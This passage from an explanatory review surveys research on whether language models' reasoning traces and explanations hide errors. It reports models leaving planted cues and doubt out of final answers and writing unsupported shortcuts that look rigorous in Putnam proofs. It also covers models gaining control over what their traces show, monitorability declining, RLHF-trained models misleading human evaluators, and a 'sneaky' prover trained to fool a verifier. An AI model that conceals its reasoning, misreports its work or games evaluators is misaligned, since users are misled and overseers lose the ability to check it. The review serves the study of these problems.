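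Those correlations look small partly because unfaithfulness is rare. If p is the share of questions in unfaithful pairs and ρ is the rank correlation with length, the AUROC of length works out as:

AUROC = 0.5 + ρ / √(12 × p × (1 − p))

Longer answers were associated with unfaithfulness in several models, sometimes strongly. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, p is 0.075 and ρ is 0.189, so the AUROC is about 0.71. The AUROC is about 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.88 for Llama 3.3, but only 0.54 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.34 for DeepSeek-V3, whose answers were shorter on unfaithful pairs. The pooled AUROC is 0.49.

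This still doesn't show that unfaithfulness made the answers longer. Every unfaithful pair contains a question that the model mostly got wrong, whereas it got both questions right in many of the other pairs. The unfaithful pairs may also have been harder. Length could instead be related to error or difficulty, as in the mathematics studies.

Allowing more reasoning also slightly increased unfaithfulness in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, the model declined to commit to an answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions, often because it lacked the information. With 64,000 tokens, it did so on only 6.5%, and on some questions that it had no basis for answering, it instead wrote a longer trace and invented reasons for a yes or no.

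### Unfaithful reasoning behind right answers

If unfaithful reasoning always led to wrong answers, a signal for one would be a signal for the other. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label traces from four models on questions about logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. These are the numbers of traces:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
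| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

About 52% of the wrong answers had unfaithful traces, compared with 23% of the right ones, but almost half of the unfaithful traces led to right answers. The experts couldn't observe what happened inside the models, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as contradictions and missing steps. Those are also signs of poor reasoning, so using them may have strengthened the link between unfaithful traces and wrong answers.

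Shen and colleagues divide unfaithful reasoning traces into two kinds. In 42% of them, the model builds reasoning to justify an answer it has already chosen. In the other 58%, the steps don't really connect to the question or the answer. This disconnected reasoning is a failure of logic, and there may be no hidden basis for the answer.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, avoid relying on an expert's impression of the whole trace. They use a capable language model to work out which earlier steps justify each later one. They then measure how much the original model's token probabilities depend on those supporting steps (D₂) and how much more they depend on everything else the model has written (D₁):

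unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Liu and colleagues calculate one unfaithfulness score for a model's answer and another for the whole trace. Suppose a trace concludes that a shop owes a customer €30, and only its third and fourth steps justify that figure. If those steps contribute 1.8 units of information to the model's prediction of "€30" and the other steps contribute 0.2, the answer's unfaithfulness is 0.2 divided by 2.0, or 0.1. To check the measure, they endorsed an answer in the prompt and told the model not to mention the endorsement. The answer score rose, from 0.031 to 0.050 on one set of mathematics problems, but the whole-trace score did not.

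For ordinary prompts, they compared both scores with the entropy of the answer and with whether it was right. These are the results for Qwen3-30B, the largest of the five models, with the comparison of right and wrong answers converted to AUROCs:

| Question set | Answer score and entropy, correlation | Whole-trace score and entropy, correlation | Answer score, AUROC for errors | Whole-trace score, AUROC for errors |
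|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.644 | 0.044 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 0.796 | 0.145 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.595 | 0.086 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Unfaithful answers correlated with uncertainty in all five models (0.33 to 0.80), but unfaithfulness across the whole trace did not. Neither score consistently identified wrong answers. When a model is uncertain between two answers, stray parts of its own text may affect which one it gives, which would reflect uncertainty rather than concealment.

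Some of that correlation probably comes from the arithmetic. When a model is almost certain of its answer, no other step can change the prediction much, so D₁ has to be small. D₁ can be larger when the model is uncertain, whatever the reason.

Liu and colleagues also looked at steps that didn't lead to the answer, the closest thing to padding in their study. On MATH, Qwen3-30B used about 140 of its 600 tokens on such steps. Traces where these steps accounted for more of the model's dependence on its earlier text didn't consistently show more uncertainty or errors.

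### Concealment by omission

Leaving something out often makes a text easier to read, although the management obfuscation hypothesis suggests that concealment produces difficult prose. An honest version of the cookware explanation might be: "I chose C because a note in the question listed C as the right answer, and copper also conducts heat well." That takes 21 words, while the misleading version has eight, a lower Fog index, and no tangled clause to arouse suspicion.

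Omissions are common signs of unfaithfulness in models' explanations too. Skipped steps made up 24% of the signs that Shen and colleagues recorded, more than any other type, followed by selective explanation at 20%.

Using a keyword search, Young found mentions of the planted cue in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the final answers that users see. The cue appeared in 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces and none of its final answers, while for Qwen3.5-27B it appeared in 99% of traces and 80% of final answers. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had acknowledged.

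That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so a reply of a line or two had little room to mention the cue, and a keyword search is more likely to find a match in thousands of tokens than in a few dozen. The gap does show that the final answer usually doesn't mention what changed it.

Explanations can omit doubt in the same way. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two films came out first, when it didn't know the release date of one of them. The model admitted uncertainty about the dates in 32% of its traces, but never in its final answers. The test covered only one pair of films, but it shows that counting hedging words in an explanation can miss doubt that the model expressed in its trace.

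Missing steps can make a solution look more rigorous. On one problem from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single case, found that it failed, and then stated a general result "after careful examination of the constraints", but its solution included no such examination. The answer was right, and a real proof would have been longer than that sentence.

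Arcuschin and colleagues found shortcuts like this in 18.8% of that model's correct Putnam answers without extended thinking and 4.4% with it. When they showed the strongest models their own steps in a new conversation, the models identified them as illogical. This makes it less likely that the models simply couldn't tell the steps were flawed, but a model that can identify a flaw when asked may not have detected it while writing.

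### How much models can control their traces

A model can conceal something in its trace only if it can control what it writes there. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that current models mostly lacked this control. The researchers gave 13 reasoning models tasks with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase letters. Depending on the model, they followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of traces. Models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then kept doing so.

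Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell as traces got longer, and in one small model it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledges that following style instructions is only a stand-in for concealment. A model might also control some features of its text better than others. Still, the results make it unlikely that those models were carefully shaping long traces to confuse a reader. Even an unreadable trace may have a mundane cause. For example, a badly configured host probably garbled the DeepSeek-R1 traces.

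OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over its reasoning trace. The more reassuring March result for reinforcement learning, which came from one small model, therefore does not always hold.

In December, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that finding, says some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified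 content out of a trace when told to, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's tests used explicit instructions, and it gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because they come from different tests and partly different models. Together they suggest that control was poor in early 2026 and has been improving. Neither shows that models use this control to hide errors.

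A model doesn't have to control its trace if it can do the work without one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued that hard tasks force a model to reason in visible text. A model can do only a limited number of steps in a row while producing one token, so for a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The argument still holds for long enough calculations, but models can now do more without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that AISI estimated would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the figure was at most about 6 minutes.

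*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly as little as 8 minutes or as much as an hour. According to The Stack, OpenAI's documentation for the model reports a "substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning can be monitored.

Someone looking for concealment, then, may have more reason to worry about a short trace than a long one. *Monitoring Monitorability*, another OpenAI study, found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor, since they contain more of what the model did.

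## How readers judge long and technical explanations

A model could learn to write long or technical explanations without any intent to hide mistakes. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. If people are more likely to believe a wrong answer when its explanation is long or uses impressive terms, this training will reward length and jargon as well as correctness.

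### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how readers react to the length of explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. Each of 301 people saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now well out of date.

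In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers reached 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations did not convey much of the information in those probabilities.

The other 179 participants read explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants' confidence rose with each increase in length. The data supported a difference in confidence between long and short explanations 25 times more strongly than no difference, and the evidence for a difference between the short and shortest ones was stronger still.

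Longer explanations didn't make readers any better at spotting errors, though. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, a difference that could easily be chance. It can be reasonable to trust an answer more when it comes with reasons, but here the models could also give reasons for wrong answers, and most participants didn't know enough to check them.

How sure the model sounded strongly affected readers. The researchers varied the wording regardless of the model's actual probability. In cases where the wording happened to match the probability, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because readers who suspect an answer is wrong still need to know a better one.

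### When jargon seems to fill a gap

Technical terms can impress readers even when they don't make an explanation longer. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Some of the explanations in these experiments were circular, such as this one for why some candy gives off light when crushed: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light."

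Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and mentioned electromagnetic waves. Additions like these raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.68 points, a little over a third of a standard deviation. Replacing plain words with jargon, while keeping the length about the same, also raised satisfaction, by 0.40 points.

In complete explanations, which described each step from cause to effect, adding jargon made no clear difference to satisfaction, and using it in place of plain words lowered satisfaction by 0.39 points. It also made these explanations harder to understand.

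Cruz and Lombrozo think readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. Participants did report fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this accounted for much of why jargon made those explanations more satisfying. Jargon made the source seem more expert in both circular and complete explanations, so perceived expertise can't by itself explain why only the circular ones became more satisfying.

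Participants also found circular explanations more satisfying when they included an invented term, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis". Satisfaction ratings were about 0.4 points higher with the invented term in one experiment and 0.3 points higher in another that presented the explanations as social media posts. Similar experiments with real terms found larger gains, but the invented terms could not have taught participants any science.

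Two simple exercises exposed the gap in circular explanations and reduced the advantage that jargon gave them, but neither removed it entirely. In one experiment, participants tried to answer a follow-up question that required the missing information, which cut the advantage from about 0.95 points to 0.55. In another, they tried to explain the phenomenon themselves, which cut it from about 1.1 points to 0.5.

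These experiments show that jargon can make an empty explanation seem better, but a circular explanation isn't necessarily wrong, so they don't show that jargon makes people believe false answers. The participants were also laypeople, whereas the analysts and investors on an earnings call often know the terms.

### Traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

Chatbot users often see a reasoning trace, a summary of one, or an explanation written after the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared these with explanations that argued both for and against the answer. They gave high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and most participants couldn't solve them.

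Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

| What participants saw with the question | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
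| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Participants were best at spotting errors when they saw arguments on both sides, but they still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. They caught wrong answers at a rate about 7 percentage points higher than when they saw only the answer, based on roughly 100 judgments of wrong answers in each group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 30% of the time.

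Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support this only weakly. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so they seem to have given readers some useful information. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 points.

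False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which says that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't. The difference in accuracy was much too small to justify that gap. The reported figures imply that about 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with 56% of those with unhelpful ones.

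A trace can be hard to follow even when the model is right. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had 100 people rate four kinds of trace for questions about which events overlapped in time. Each kind had 25 raters, who scored five examples on scales from 1 to 5:

| Kind of trace | "I understood the reasoning" | Mental demand |
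|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries of those traces | 4.55 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.27 | 2.92 |
| Correct steps generated by a program | 4.56 | 2.31 |

R1's traces were the least interpretable on every measure. But when the researchers trained four small models on each kind of text, three of the four were most accurate after training on R1's traces. The program's correct steps, which readers generally found clearest, were among the worst for training.

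Bhambri and colleagues kept only traces that led to right answers in the training set, so the tiring prose there was not a sign of error. They didn't test whether readers could spot mistakes in any of the four kinds of trace, and pleasant prose might be no easier to check.

### When approval becomes the reward

Developers can't ask people to judge every answer during training, so they usually build a reward model, a program that imitates human choices by giving each answer a score. If two answers score s₁ and s₂, the usual formula for the chance that people prefer the first is:

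P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from data used to train several reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. If the jargon alone caused this, the formula makes it worth about 0.18 points. Adding jargon could earn a model this small bonus on every answer, right or wrong.

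Answers that contain jargon can also be better in other ways, so people may not have liked the jargon itself. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite answers to change one feature at a time, such as jargon, length or vagueness. For each pair of answers, they compared the choices of four reward models with the choice of the majority of three people. The reward models disagreed with the people on more than half of the pairs testing jargon and more than half of those testing vagueness.

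Across the five features tested, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. People were slightly less likely to choose responses with these features when little else differed, but the reward models were more likely to choose them. A model trained on a reward model's scores could end up writing more jargon than people want.

Further training can fix part of this problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on more pairs of answers, in which the one with the exaggerated feature was always marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, but by only 3.4 for length.

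Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had earlier tested whether such training makes errors harder for people to catch. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story or ten minutes to judge each program. These are the shares of wrong outputs that they accepted:

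| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but the style of their errors had changed in opposite directions in the two tasks. Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and therefore easier to believe, much like the coherent wrong answers in Akimitsu's economics exam.

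Wrong programs became more convoluted, with fewer separate functions and more complex control flow. The evaluators struggled to follow them and relied on simple tests instead. Because training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, many wrong programs also passed the evaluators' tests.

A later review of the code cast doubt on these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so training could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

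When the reviewers gave both models the full story and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They re-ran only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. One of the original researchers told them the omission was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either.

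The programs may also have been convoluted because training limited each one to 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues suggest may have rewarded dense code. They still think human feedback can teach models to mislead people, but the sizes of the effects Wen and colleagues found don't reliably indicate how often ordinary training does this.

### Training for solutions that others can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers avoids the problem of flattering readers, but it can make the text harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible even though the answers were right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower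 and less accurate, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve.

The researchers then added a small model, the verifier, to check the solutions. In each round they first trained the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. They then trained the larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the "helpful" role it had to write right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role wrong ones that did so. The reward was:

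reward = c × r × v if v is above 0, and −1 otherwise

Here v is how far the verifier's score exceeds the average for a batch of solutions, c is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and r is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A correct solution with a v of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6 in the helpful role and −0.6 in the sneaky role. A solution that scores below average gets −1 in either role. The next round's verifier trained on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones that fooled the previous verifier.

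After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as those the model wrote before this training, and the helpful solutions were right much more often. They were still right less often than solutions from a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The method worked when training the verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover, but failed when the verifier was much smaller than that or as large as the prover.

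The sneaky solutions also became harder to catch. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound but had a subtle flaw, such as an equation that didn't match the problem. People judged them less accurately as the rounds went on, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training to fool a checker made wrong solutions look more orderly, which is the opposite of what the obfuscation hypothesis predicts.

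*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding the tax by splitting the work between two models. The solver is trained only to get the answer right, and the translator turns its solution into a form that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. The paper proves that when neither the translator nor the verifier can gain by changing strategy, the translation is both checkable and faithful to the solver's solution. Training may not reach that point, but if it does, the reader will get a tidy text whether the problem was easy or hard for the solver, so length and hedging may no longer hint at an error.
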